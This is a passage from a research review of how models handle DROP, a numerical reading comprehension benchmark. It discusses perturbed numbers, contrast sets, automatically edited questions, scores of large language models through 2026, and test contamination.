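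The scores on changed passages mean little if the new reference answers are wrong. Kim and colleagues give the example of a county with 49,927 people, 18,009 households and 12,192 families, and a question that asks for the total, 80,128. Multiplying all three numbers by 100 also multiplies the total by 100, to 8,012,800. They justify this by the distributive law and add that "the same rule applies to other perturbation methods".

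The rule fails for addition. Adding 100 to each of the three figures raises the total by 300, giving 50,027 + 18,109 + 12,292 = 80,428. Adding 100 to the old answer gives only 80,228.

The error is worse for subtraction. A 45-yard field goal is 12 yards longer than a 33-yard one. Adding 100 to both distances leaves the difference at 12 (145 − 133), but the rule changes the reference answer to 112, so a model that subtracts correctly would get no credit.

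More generally, a DROP sum has the form s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …, where each a is a number in the passage and each s is +1 or −1. If every a increases by k, then

new answer = old answer + k(s₁ + s₂ + …).

When k is added to every a, adding k to the answer is correct only if the signs add up to 1, as they do when the answer is a single number from the passage. The signs add up to 0 for a simple subtraction and 2 for the sum of two numbers. Multiplying every a by k always multiplies the answer by k.

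As their one safeguard, Kim and colleagues accepted both the original answer and the changed one when the original was a whole number from 0 to 9, so that the changes would not invalidate questions that ask for a count. This rule also covers small differences, such as 31 − 24 = 7, but not larger ones, such as 12.

The multiplied sets may contain wrong answers too. Dates stay the same, so a war that began in 1683 and ended in 1698 still lasted 15 years. But the reference answer is just "15", which looks like an ordinary count. If the software multiplied it by 100, it would wrongly become 1,500 years. The paper gives no rule for such cases.

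*Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering* changed the values of numbers in a set of short arithmetic word problems but not in DROP, because DROP doesn't record which numbers in the passage an answer came from. Without that record, a program can't determine whether the answer "15" is the difference between two dates or between two field goals.

The official page for the paper by Kim and colleagues links to a PDF and a video but not to any code. An unsigned web page, *Dataset DROP for Extrapolation*, describes six changed versions of the test, while the paper has four. Kim and colleagues may have calculated the answers correctly but described the procedure badly. Only the answers in the files they used could show whether they did.

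### How much of the fall could be wrong labels

The scores suggest that the addition sets have a problem. Adding 10 turns a 31-yard field goal into an ordinary 41-yard one, yet NumNet+ lost 18 points of F1. Adding 100 puts most field goals well outside the usual range, but NumNet+ scored almost the same as with 10. If unfamiliar numbers were the cause, adding 100 should have lowered the score clearly more than adding 10, whereas wrong reference answers would lower both scores by about the same amount.

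Both research groups tested NAQANet, which allows another check. Its overall F1 fell by 1.5 points when Wallace and colleagues added between 1 and 20 to its internal numbers, and by 5.6 points when Kim and colleagues added 10 in the text. It fell by 10.4 points when Wallace and colleagues multiplied by 11 to 100, and by 23.2 when Kim and colleagues multiplied by 100. Wallace and colleagues changed all the numbers, including dates, so one might expect their test to lower F1 more. The two procedures differ in other ways, but wrong reference answers would produce this pattern.

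Wrong labels probably can't explain all of NumNet+'s loss, however. With 10 added, GenBERT's EM fell by about 8 points, from 68.80 to 60.67, and wrong labels can hardly account for more than that. NumNet+ answers more questions correctly, so one would expect it to lose more on the same questions, perhaps 10 points. Its EM fell by nearly 18, from 81.07 to 63.38, and the paper doesn't explain why it was so much more sensitive than GenBERT to such a small change.

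The addition sets are therefore poor evidence about extrapolation. The multiplied sets are better evidence, and an experiment with a different way of writing numbers shows that much of GenBERT's drop in performance on them was a real failure to extrapolate.

### Writing out the place of each digit

Kim and colleagues retrained GenBERT on DROP with the numbers written in other ways. In their own notation, E-digit, each digit comes with the letter e and its power of ten. The number 2015 becomes

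2 e 3 0 e 2 1 e 1 5 e 0,

which stands for 2 × 10³ + 0 × 10² + 1 × 10¹ + 5 × 10⁰. The training numbers kept their original values, so the model had no extra practice with large ones. These are the results with the test numbers multiplied by 100.

| Notation | How it writes 2015 | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBERT's own | Digits joined as parts of one word | 42.78 | 45.10 |
| 10e-based | 2 10e3 0 10e2 1 10e1 5 10e0 | 43.02 | 49.94 |
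| Digit | 2 0 1 5 | 44.97 | 51.76 |
| 10-based | 2 1000 0 100 1 10 5 1 | 49.24 | 56.47 |
| E-digit | 2 e 3 0 e 2 1 e 1 5 e 0 | 57.91 | 63.98 |

Geva and colleagues had already built GenBERT to split numbers into digits, so splitting alone can't explain E-digit's advantage. E-digit also marks each digit's place. The 10-based and 10e-based notations do this too, but they need a new symbol for every extra digit, and a model may have seen the symbol for millions only a few times. E-digit uses the same letter for every place and a digit to identify the place. Kim and colleagues think this reuse explains why E-digit helps with longer numbers.

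EM is safer to rely on than F1 here. On number answers in the add-100 set, E-digit has an EM of 62.42 and an F1 of 75.03. DROP's scoring gives no credit for a wrong number, so EM and F1 should be nearly equal, as they are for GenBERT's own notation (62.05 and 62.06). Perhaps the scoring program treated the parts of an E-digit number as separate words and gave credit for each match. The breakdown by answer type also contains at least one error, because the Digit notation has an overall F1 of 67.90 on the add-100 set although no answer type scores above 64.58.

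The ordinary GenBERT's EM fell 26 points, from 68.80 on the original questions to 42.78 on the times-100 set. E-digit scored 15 points higher than the ordinary GenBERT on the times-100 set but slightly lower on the original questions, at 68.14, so it wasn't simply a better model. Wrong reference answers can't explain the 15-point gap either, because both versions were scored against the same ones. At least 15 of the 26 points therefore seem to come from how GenBERT handled large numbers. The other 11 could come from the same weakness, wrong reference answers or both.

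On the add-100 set, E-digit raised EM only from 56.73 to 59.97. A gain this small would be expected if much of the loss on that set came from faulty answers, which changing the number notation cannot fix.

Multiplying by 100 is an easier test than multiplying by 37 would be, because it only adds two zeros. In E-digit, 45 is "4 e 1 5 e 0" and 4500 is "4 e 3 5 e 2 0 e 1 0 e 0", so the model can do much the same calculation with different place labels.

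In *How to Leverage Digit Embeddings to Represent Numbers?*, Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024) still described understanding numbers as a challenge for language models. They noted that asking for 100 + 200 instead of 1 + 2 could substantially affect performance.

### Unfamiliar numbers and spurious patterns

Several experiments suggest that models that failed on large numbers had often learned a sound method that worked only for small ones.

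Wallace and colleagues retrained NAQANet with an extra copy of every comparison and superlative question, in which they multiplied the passage's numbers by 1 to 10 and then added 0 to 20. They tested it on passages with larger changes, multiplying by 11 to 20 and adding 21 to 40. The extra copies doubled its F1 on superlative questions about those passages.

Retraining also recovered most of the accuracy lost to unfamiliar notation. *Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering* tested two general text models, T5 and BART, on DROP questions with number answers. When the numbers were written as words, T5's accuracy fell from 49.42% to 38.80% and BART's from 50.36% to 35.62%. Adding ".0" to whole numbers lowered T5's accuracy to 41.72% and BART's to 39.30%. After training on passages with the same changes, both models scored within 2 points of their original results.

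In *Reflection of Thought*, Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2022) got better answers from such models without retraining them. Suppose a question requires calculating 10,477 − 7,459. Their program replaces these numbers with small ones, such as 10 and 7, and the model answers 3. After several such trials, the program infers that the model is subtracting the second number from the first, and does the same with the original numbers to get 3,018. The method consistently improved results on several tests of numerical reasoning, with models that included BART, T5 and GPT-3. On the questions it corrected, the model had apparently chosen the right operation but made a mistake in the calculation.

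Models like NumNet+ leave the arithmetic to ordinary code, so large numbers can't cause this kind of error in them, but these models can still pick the wrong numbers. T5 and BART also had trouble with this. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence containing numbers, T5's accuracy fell to 37.63% and BART's to 38.69%, and retraining with such sentences raised accuracy by little more than a point. Choosing the relevant numbers was evidently harder to teach than a new notation. In DROP, though, an added sentence about another field goal might change the correct answer.

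Passing a test with larger numbers doesn't rule out spurious patterns, either. A model that has learned to answer that a town has more people than households will still be right after both figures grow a hundredfold. A model that always subtracts the second census figure from the first will also still be right, if it leaves the subtraction to code. These models could do better on Kim and colleagues' passages with multiplied numbers than a model that does compare numbers but can only compare small ones.

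Putting larger numbers in a passage would expose some shortcuts. Most field goals are between about 20 and 60 yards, so a model might recognise a field goal's distance by its size instead of by the words around it. It would then miss a 4,500-yard field goal. But a low score could also mean that the model can't compare large numbers.

The losses Kim and colleagues measured therefore support a different criticism of the leading models from the one Al-Negheimish and colleagues made. They show that the models' methods did not carry over to unfamiliar numbers, whether or not those methods were sound. A test can detect a model that answers "people" regardless of the figures only if the number of households is larger than the number of people.

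## Questions and passages edited so that the answer changes

Instead of scrambling the text, other researchers changed a question or passage as little as possible, usually in a way that changed the right answer. Because these edits leave spurious patterns in place, a model that relies on those patterns will tend to repeat its old answer and get the question wrong. Gardner and colleagues called a test question together with its edited versions a contrast set, and wrote 623 contrast sets for DROP.

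### Three kinds of edit

Three people wrote 947 edits of DROP test questions in about 16 hours, or roughly one a minute. They did not check the edits against a model, because that would have tailored the test to one model's weaknesses.

Some edits add steps of reasoning. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, give an example about auction prices for paintings by Jean-Michel Basquiat. One painting sold for $14.6 million in 2007, another for $13,522,500 in 2008, and a third for $57.3 million in 2016. The original question asks how many more dollars the 2007 painting brought than the 2008 one, and the answer is 14,600,000 − 13,522,500 = 1,077,500. The edited question asks how many more dollars the 2016 painting brought than the other two combined, which changes the answer to 57,300,000 − (14,600,000 + 13,522,500) = 29,177,500.

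Other edits reverse part of the question's meaning, for instance by changing "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier". Gardner and colleagues also counted changes from "how many countries" to "which countries" as edits of this kind.

The remaining edits deal with the order of events. DROP's passages usually mention events in the order they happened. In one passage, the Spanish regain Bahia and Breda from the Dutch in the spring of 1625 and repulse the English at Cadiz in the autumn. The edited passage moves the fighting at Cadiz to the winter of the year before, but still mentions it second. A model that picks the event mentioned first will now choose the later one.

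For some questions, the editors reordered the events in the passage without changing their dates, or swapped the order of the two events in the question. These edits don't change the correct answer, but they can change the answer of a model that relies on the order in which events are mentioned.

### How MTMSN did

Consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which a model answers every member correctly, including the original question. For DROP, Gardner and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above 0.8.

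MTMSN, the only model tested on the DROP contrast sets, scored 79.9 F1 on the original test and 54.2 on the edited questions, with a consistency of 39.0%. The drop of 25.7 points was the largest among the ten datasets for which contrast sets were made, although the sets differ too much for a strict comparison.

MTMSN adjusted its answers to many of the edits, since it would be hard to score 54.2 by always repeating its old answers. A repeated answer would be right only where an edit left the correct answer unchanged, or where the old answer had been wrong and happened to fit the new question.

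Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 of the edits by kind.

| Kind of edit | Edits in the sample | MTMSN's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Added reasoning steps | 38 | 67.5 |
| Reversed meaning | 37 | 53.2 |
| Reordered events | 25 | 47.3 |

With only 25 edits, the margin of error for reordered events is about 20 points either way, so the ranking is uncertain. But 47.3 is a poor score for questions that mostly name two events, since a coin toss would get about half of them right. The average may also combine very different results. A model that always picked the event mentioned first in the passage would still answer correctly if the editors swapped the two events in the question, but would fail if they changed the dates or rearranged the passage. Gardner and colleagues do not give separate scores for these cases.

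### How much consistency chance would give

A consistency of 39.0% sounds low beside an F1 of 79.9, but any model that makes mistakes will have a lower consistency than accuracy, because one wrong answer spoils a whole set. The 623 sets have an average of 947 / 623 = 1.52 edits each. Suppose MTMSN had a 79.9% chance of answering each original question correctly and a 54.2% chance for each edit, with its errors falling independently. Its expected consistency would be about

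0.799 × 0.542^1.52 ≈ 0.31, or 31%.

This figure is rough because it treats F1 as the percentage of correct answers and assumes every set has the average number of edits. If 299 sets had one edit and 324 had two, for the same total of 947, the figure would be 33%, and a more uneven spread would raise it further.

MTMSN's consistency was somewhat higher than independent errors would produce, so its right answers clustered in certain sets. It may have understood some passages well enough to answer any question that came with them. But clustering also arises if some sets are easier than others, for instance because the passage is short, so the extra consistency is weak evidence of understanding.

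Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out the chance level exactly for sets with one original and one edit. Suppose there are n such pairs and a model gives a right answers in total. If every arrangement of those right answers is equally likely, the probability that exactly c pairs are fully correct is

P(c) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a),

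where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The first term chooses the fully correct pairs. The second chooses the pairs that get one right answer each, and the power of 2 covers which member of each pair is right. The last term counts all the ways to place a right answers among 2n questions. The formula assumes that all questions are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is not the case in practice.

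They applied it to four of Gardner and colleagues' other datasets. Two of the models had almost the same consistency, but one was well below what chance would give and the other was close to it. The first, a parser (a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together), averaged 55.3% accuracy, so chance would give a consistency of about 0.553², or 31%. Its actual consistency was 17.3%. The second, which answered questions about cause and effect, averaged 40.1% accuracy, for which chance would give about 16%, and its consistency was 17.6%.

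The parser's result is the clearer sign of a shortcut. The phrase beginning with "with" modifies "talks" in "demanded talks with local US commanders" but modifies "demanded" in "demanded talks with great urgency". A parser that always attaches such a phrase to the same word gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, which pushes consistency below chance. MTMSN shows no such pattern on DROP as a whole. It might show one on questions about event order, but no one has published its consistency by kind of edit.

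### Edits written by a program

Writing edits by hand is slow, so Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, automated the work. Geva and Berant had also helped build GenBERT. One of their examples asks which group in a county is smaller according to the census, people or households. A language model trained on 23,800 questions with worked decompositions first breaks the question into steps:

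1. the size of the group of people in the county
2. the size of the group of households in the county
3. which is smaller, #1 or #2

A simple rule then replaces "smaller" with "highest" in the last step. A second language model turns the edited steps back into a question, "which group in the county from the county is larger", which is clumsy but clear enough. The program gets the new answer without using the passage. It finds the two candidates in the question and takes the one that was not the original answer, so the answer changes from "households" to "people".

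Another rule turns a difference into a sum. A question about how many more native speakers Hindi has than Kannada becomes one about how many the two languages have in total. The program looks for two numbers in the passage whose difference is the original answer, then adds them. It discards the question if more than one pair of numbers fits, or if the original answer is below 10 and so might be a count. The made-up question about the Bears' field goals would be discarded for both reasons, because its answer was 7 and both 31 − 24 and 10 − 3 give 7.

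A third rule removes a step from the question. For example, a question about the adult population of a place called Cunter, excluding seniors, becomes a question about its whole adult population. No rule can produce the new answer, so the program gets it from a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and BoolQ. When this model answers incorrectly, its wrong answer is used as the reference answer.

Geva and colleagues generated 61,231 edited questions from 6,053 of DROP's development questions. About 92% of the edited questions are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a league started with more than two teams. DROP has no yes-or-no questions, so the researchers left these out when they tested TASE. Of the remaining 5,026 edits, 68% remove a step and 22% reverse a comparison.

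Three crowd workers checked each of 1,235 sampled edits, and a majority of the three accepted 85% of them. The rate was 97.2% for yes-or-no questions but 55.1% for edits that replace a question's last step with a different kind of step, such as asking how many years later the second gallery opened instead of which gallery opened first. Weighting each type's rate by its number of edits suggests that about 83% of the questions TASE was tested on were valid.

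Geva and colleagues measured TASE's F1 score after ordinary training and after training that included automatically edited versions of DROP's training questions.

| Test questions | Ordinary training | Training with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original development questions | 83.5 | 83.7 |
| All automatic edits | 54.8 | 66.5 |
| Unchecked edits, same mix of kinds as the checked ones | 57.3 | 68.0 |
| Edits that the crowd workers accepted | 65.9 | 75.2 |
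| Gardner and colleagues' hand-written edits | 60.4 | 61.1 |

After ordinary training, TASE scored 28.7 points lower on the automatic edits than on the original questions. The table gives a rough breakdown of this drop. Faulty edits account for 8.6 points, the difference between TASE's scores on the accepted edits and on an unchecked sample with the same mix. The mix itself accounts for another 2.5. The other 17.6 points remain even on questions that people had checked, so TASE had trouble with valid edits too.

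TASE's score fell most, by almost 50 points, on questions with a step removed. This is odd because these questions require less reasoning than the originals. A person who can work out how many adults in Cunter are not seniors can surely say how many adults there are. Geva and colleagues concluded that TASE does poorly on the intermediate steps of questions it can answer as a whole, which would suggest that it often reaches the answer without them.

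However, some of the loss may have occurred because the shortened questions were unlike those in the training data. The BiDAF filter kept many simple lookups out of DROP's training questions, and removing a step from a question often turns it into a simple lookup. UnifiedQA, a general model trained on several question-answering datasets, did at least as well on the shortened questions as on the originals. But it scored almost zero when an edit turned a sum into a difference or a difference into a sum.

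### Training on edited questions

If models learn shortcuts because they work on the training data, adding questions on which the shortcuts fail should help. For each kind of edit, Geva and colleagues tried adding new questions equal to at most 3%, 5% or 10% of the training set, and kept whichever amount worked best on the automatic edits. On the edits that crowd workers had accepted, the gap between TASE's scores on original and edited questions shrank from 17.6 points to 8.5. Consistency across all the automatic sets rose from 35.7% to 48.9%, and TASE's score on the original questions did not fall.

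TASE's score on the hand-written edits, however, rose only from 60.4 to 61.1, so most of what it learned seems to have been specific to the program's edits. UnifiedQA, trained in the same way, fell from 30.0 to 29.6.

This is partly because the two sets test different things. The program never changes a passage, so a model can't learn from its questions to handle events in an unusual order. It also removes steps, whereas the human editors added them. But both sets reverse comparisons, and reversed meanings made up 37% of the hand-written edits that Gardner and colleagues sorted. If TASE had gained 9 points on those alone, as it did on the accepted automatic edits, its overall score would have risen by more than 3 points. The hand-written set is too small to measure a difference of that size precisely, but the result gives little sign that even the skill of handling reversals carried over.

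Training on edited questions has also helped models that answer questions about images. *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021) reports that two models did almost as well on edited questions as on ordinary ones after training on more edits. The same method produced the training and test edits, so the result doesn't show how the models would have handled other kinds of edits.

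More varied training data did improve scores on DROP's hand-written edits. In *Teaching Broad Reasoning Skills for Multi-Step QA by Generating Hard Contexts*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) kept real questions but had a program write new passages for them, designed so that a model that skips a step gets the wrong answer. One question asks how many touchdowns Edward threw in the first quarter. In the new passage, Edward throws four touchdowns, two of them in the first quarter, and other players throw two more in that quarter. A model that ignores either "Edward" or "first quarter" will count four instead of the correct two. The passage also says that Tom threw one touchdown in the second quarter, so a model can't find the answer without reading the question.

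Trivedi and colleagues made 525,000 questions covering about 900 patterns of reasoning, and trained general text models on them before training on DROP. This raised F1 by 5 to 8 points on both the hand-written contrast set and the one from *Break, Perturb, Build*. It also raised scores on ordinary questions in four datasets by up to 13 points, so the models may have improved at reading in general without relying any less on shortcuts. Testing whether they rely less on shortcuts would require comparing the gap in scores between original and edited questions before and after the training.

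Added data probably removes only the shortcuts that fail on it. Training on reversed comparisons can teach a model to use the word "smaller", but it doesn't discourage the model from treating the order of events in a passage as chronological. Repairing a model this way requires either knowing its shortcuts in advance or covering so many kinds of reasoning that few shortcuts still work.

### Goals that were almost scored

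A single word in a passage can also change the answer. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, used a program to write short reports of imaginary football (soccer) matches. In one, Naomi Daniel curls in a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins then scores from 23 metres. The question is who scored the farthest goal, and the answer is Naomi Daniel. If Daniel instead "almost curled in" a goal, the answer becomes Amanda Collins. Inserting "couldn't", "was prevented from" or "lacked the nerve to" has the same effect.

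A model that gets the altered report wrong may have missed the word "almost", or it may just be bad at unfamiliar football reports. To separate the two, Schlegel and colleagues made three versions of each report:

- the baseline, in which Daniel scores
- the intervention, in which she almost scores
- the control, which leaves out the sentence about Daniel altogether

The right answer to the control is also Amanda Collins. A model that answers both the baseline and the control correctly has shown that it can handle the question and this style of writing. The researchers then looked only at these cases and asked how often the model was also right on the intervention. They called the result DICE, for Domain Independent Consistency Evaluation:

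DICE = |B ∩ I ∩ C| / |B ∩ C|.

B, I and C are the sets of reports for which the model answers the baseline, intervention and control correctly, and the vertical bars count the reports in a set. If a model gets both the baseline and the control right for 400 reports, and the intervention right for 80 of those, its DICE is 80/400, or 20%. A model that ignores "almost" will answer "Naomi Daniel" both times and score 0.

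Schlegel and colleagues made 4,200 such triples and tested 12 types of model, training each separately on four reading datasets. DROP was one of the four, but they used only DROP questions whose answer is a single span of the passage, and the models could answer only with text. They tested none of the six DROP-specific models. The table gives results for some of the models trained on DROP.

| Model | F1 on DROP's single-span questions | DICE |
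|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 56.8 | 18% |
| BERT (large) | 68.7 | 16% |
| T5 (large) | 75.3 | 8% |
| ALBERT (extra large) | 81.8 | 40% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 82.8 | 20% |
| ALBERT (largest) | 84.5 | 23% |

The average DICE score after training on DROP was 20%, compared with 17% to 20% for the other three datasets. The second-largest ALBERT had the highest overall score, 40%, but the largest ALBERT did better on DROP and much worse on the altered reports. A high score on DROP's questions evidently didn't predict whether a model would recognize that a goal hadn't happened. RoBERTa's 20% is particularly relevant because NumNet+ and TASE both use RoBERTa as their encoder, although their extra parts and training on all of DROP's questions might have changed the result.

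Across all the datasets, 82% of the wrong answers to altered reports repeated the baseline answer, so most errors came from ignoring the insertion rather than processing it incorrectly. Crowd workers answered 87% of a sample of 100 altered reports correctly.

The training data rarely required models to account for words such as "almost". Schlegel and colleagues read 647 questions from the four datasets in which such a word appeared close to the answer, and the word affected which answer was right in only one of them. A small BERT model trained on 12,000 of the artificial reports, with and without insertions, reached a DICE of 98%, so the models could have learned the skill. That model may have relied partly on patterns in the program's sentences, because a version trained with the question blanked out still got 28% of the altered reports right, compared with 5% for random guessing.

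### Are edited questions just harder or noisier?

People might also do worse on edited questions, either because these require more reasoning or because their reference answers contain more mistakes. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of their ten datasets, but not on DROP. They used at least 100 original questions from each dataset and one edit per question, and no one answered edits they had written.

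| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Fall for people | Fall for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| Arguments for and against a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Tracking who is who in a passage (Quoref) | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| Cause and effect (ROPES) | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

Quoref is probably the best guide to how many points people would lose on DROP's edits, since its answers are also short and its editors also added steps to questions. People lost 6.8 points on Quoref's edits. If they lost as much on DROP's, extra difficulty and noise would explain about a quarter of MTMSN's 25.7-point fall.

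MTMSN's results also count against difficulty as the main cause. It scored highest on the edits that added steps, and lower on those that changed "longest" to "shortest" or moved an event, which require about as much reasoning as the originals. The sample was small, and the added steps followed patterns common in DROP's training questions, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Gill and colleagues asked 16 language researchers whether questions and edits followed the instructions for writing them. The researchers accepted 84.4% of the hand-written edits that added steps and 78.1% of DROP's original questions. They saw only about 30 of each and did not check the reference answers, but nothing in their judgments suggests that the edits were sloppier than the original questions. Even if 15% of the edits had faulty answers, a model that scored 79.9 on the rest and zero on the faulty ones would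 reach 68, well above MTMSN's 54.2.

Faulty reference answers can't explain why MTMSN answered every question correctly in only 39.0% of the DROP sets. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, did so in 53.5% of them, and apart from lucky matches, the reference answers in those sets must be usable.

The choice of questions is a more serious problem. MTMSN's 79.9 is its score on DROP's original test, not on the 623 questions that the editors picked, which may have been harder even before they were edited. Gill and colleagues found signs of this in a small sample of questions to which the editors had added steps. GPT-4o scored 61.7 F1 on the original versions of these questions and 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the test as a whole. If the chosen questions were also harder for MTMSN, their selection caused part of its apparent drop. Gardner and colleagues could have settled this by reporting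 MTMSN's score on the 623 originals.

Automatic edits can be valid but less demanding than those people write. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new DROP questions and add steps to them, and kept only those that a researcher judged valid. All five language models they tested did better on these than on the human-written questions and edits. For o3-mini, consistency was 76% on the generated pairs and 60% on the human ones.

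### Passing without reading

Contrast sets can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because no one can write every possible edit. Partial-input tests have the same limitation, and Schlegel and colleagues say their football reports do too.

A model could answer both versions of the census question from *Break, Perturb, Build* correctly without using either figure in the passage. The pair detects a model that always answers "people", because that answer is wrong when the question asks which group is smaller. But a model that learned to answer "people" to "larger" and "households" to "smaller" would get both questions right for practically any town, and so count as consistent. Training on reversed comparisons might even teach it this rule.

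Edits to the passage are harder to pass this way, because the question stays the same and the new answer can only come from the passage. A model that ignored the passage would give the same answer about Bahia and Cadiz before and after the edit. But the edited passage places the fighting at Cadiz in "winter the year earlier", and a model might have learned to choose the event next to the word "earlier". To rule that out, an editor would have to make the same change using plain dates.

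## Large language models on DROP

OpenAI's o3-mini, which did better than MTMSN on DROP's contrast sets, is a large language model with no parts built for DROP. Such models answer DROP questions from instructions or a few examples, and they have replaced the DROP-specific models. They avoid several of the older models' shortcuts, but their training data includes much of Wikipedia, where DROP's passages come from.

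### What changed when general models took over

Developers create a base model by training a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They then usually train it further to follow instructions. To test a model on DROP, a researcher gives it the passage and the question, sometimes after a few solved examples, and the model writes its answer as ordinary text.

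A model that writes text avoids the limits of NAQANet's design, because it doesn't have to choose a count from ten digits or give each number a plus or a minus. It can also write out its reasoning before the answer. For the question about ethnic groups in Skopje, it can list the Turks, the Bosniaks and the Vlachs with their populations, and then count three. Each step can use what the model has already written, so it can add up a quarterback's yards and then use the total to find his name. Geva and colleagues had pointed out that the older designs couldn't do this.

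In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues measured how written-out reasoning affected accuracy on DROP, using a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code. On non-football questions, accuracy was about 59% when the examples in the prompt showed only answers, 75% when they also showed the reasoning, and 82% when the model first split each question into simpler ones. On football questions, examples with reasoning lowered accuracy slightly, from 63% to 60%, while splitting the questions raised it to 73%.

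A model that hasn't been trained on DROP's 77,409 training questions can't have learned from them that "2" is the most common answer to "How many" questions, or that the crowd workers tended to name the correct candidate first. It also hasn't been trained as NAQANet was, with a search that gave credit for any calculation that produced the correct answer.

These protections are incomplete. Some general models did train on DROP, because the FLAN collection, which Google used to teach Flan-T5 and other models to follow instructions, includes DROP's training questions. Developers also now use reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. If the reward depends only on the final answer, this training again rewards faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right number as much as sound reasoning.

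Other shortcuts never depended on DROP's training questions. Any model trained on a wide range of text will learn that a town usually has more people than households and that a history usually tells events in order. Its training data will also include thousands of Wikipedia census passages with the same layout. A large language model, unlike NAQANet, can also draw on memorized facts, so it may be able to give the outcome of a famous battle or football game without using the passage.

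### Published scores, from GPT-3 to 2026

Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3 on DROP's development questions in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 scored 23.6 F1 with no examples, 34.3 with one and 36.5 with 20. The examples alone raised its score by 13 points. Its best score was about 10 points below that of NAQANet, which was trained on DROP.

GPT-4 scored an F1 of 80.9 on DROP with three examples in the prompt, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. DROP was the only test in the report's main table of academic benchmarks on which GPT-4 scored below the best specialised system, the combined version of QDGAT, which scored 88.4.

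The table also includes scores that Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek published for their own models. The last four rows come from two DeepSeek reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Year of report | Examples shown | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 20 | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3 | 80.9 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | Varied | 82.4 |
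| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 3 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 3 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, base model | 2026 | 1 | 88.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, base model | 2026 | 1 | 88.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, base model | 2026 | 1 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, base model | 2026 | 1 | 87.9 |

The lower scores in 2026 do not show a decline from DeepSeek-R1, because the last four rows are for base models, while DeepSeek-R1 is a finished model that reasons at length before it answers.

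DeepSeek's four base models score within a point of each other on DROP. DeepSeek counts scores as level if they differ by 0.3 or less, which makes V4-Flash and V4-Pro equal, although V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If DeepSeek used all 9,536 development questions, the margin of error on each score is about 0.6 points either way, so even the half-point gain from V3.2 to V4-Pro may be chance. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, V3.2 scored 28.3 and V4-Pro scored 55.2, so DROP evidently no longer measures whatever improved between them.

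Scores have levelled off below the human F1 of 96.42. DeepSeek-R1 falls short of a perfect score by about twice as much as humans do, although faults in the scoring and reference answers may explain part of the difference.

Reports still use DROP in late 2026, mainly for base models. *Think Twice* (2026), the October report on the Metis-1.6 model family, includes it among 50 tests, all run with identical prompts and scoring. In one comparison, limited to models that could run on a 16-gigabyte graphics card, DROP scores ranged from 29.91 to 71.68, so the test can still separate weaker models.

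These reports don't all test and score models the same way. *TuringLLM* (August 2026) describes a test with no examples, scored by exact match (EM) on 6,114 of the development questions, less than two-thirds of the set. DeepSeek gives the model one example and reports F1. GPT-3's results show how much the number of examples can matter, and EM is stricter than F1, so the two reports' scores can't be ranked together.

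The strongest commercial models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, appear to have no public DROP scores. The figures for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are for models now several generations old.

### Wikipedia passages and leaked answers

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. For DROP, this material may be the Wikipedia passage or the question together with its answer.

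The answer to one DROP question is the difference between a painting's sale price of $16.3 million and its high estimate of $12 million. A model trained on the passage may have memorized both figures. This gives it little advantage, because the test supplies the passage and the model still has to pick the two figures and subtract. But if the training data contained a copy of the DROP file, with the question next to the answer 4300000, the model could repeat the answer without using the passage or calculating anything.

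Developers usually check for contamination by searching the training data for text that also appears in the test. Brown and colleagues did this for GPT-3 and flagged more than 90% of DROP's examples. They inspected some of the matches by hand, and in each one the training data contained the source text but not the question and answer. The high overlap is therefore not evidence that GPT-3 had memorised answers, and neither is its F1 of 36.5.

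OpenAI's report on GPT-4 found that about 21% of DROP overlapped with the model's training data. GPT-4 scored 82.8 on a sample of questions without overlap, slightly above its 80.9 on the whole test, so contamination doesn't seem to have raised its score. However, a search for identical text misses reworded or translated answers.

The risk that training data contains the answers has probably grown since then. The development questions and their answers have been public since 2019, and training sets have become much larger. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a training set of more than 32 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, about a hundred times as many as GPT-3 trained on. The Allen Institute for AI's hidden test set protected against such leaks, but the leaderboard for that set has closed.

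The two problems also need different remedies. A developer can search the training data for copies of the DROP files and delete them. Deleting Wikipedia would make the model worse at nearly everything, and many of the same facts would remain in text from other websites.

Contamination makes the missing-passage test harder to interpret. When NAQANet answered comparison questions without the right passage, it must have used clues in the questions, because it had little other information to use. A large language model that answered them without the right passage might be using those clues, facts memorized from Wikipedia, or the memorized reference answer.

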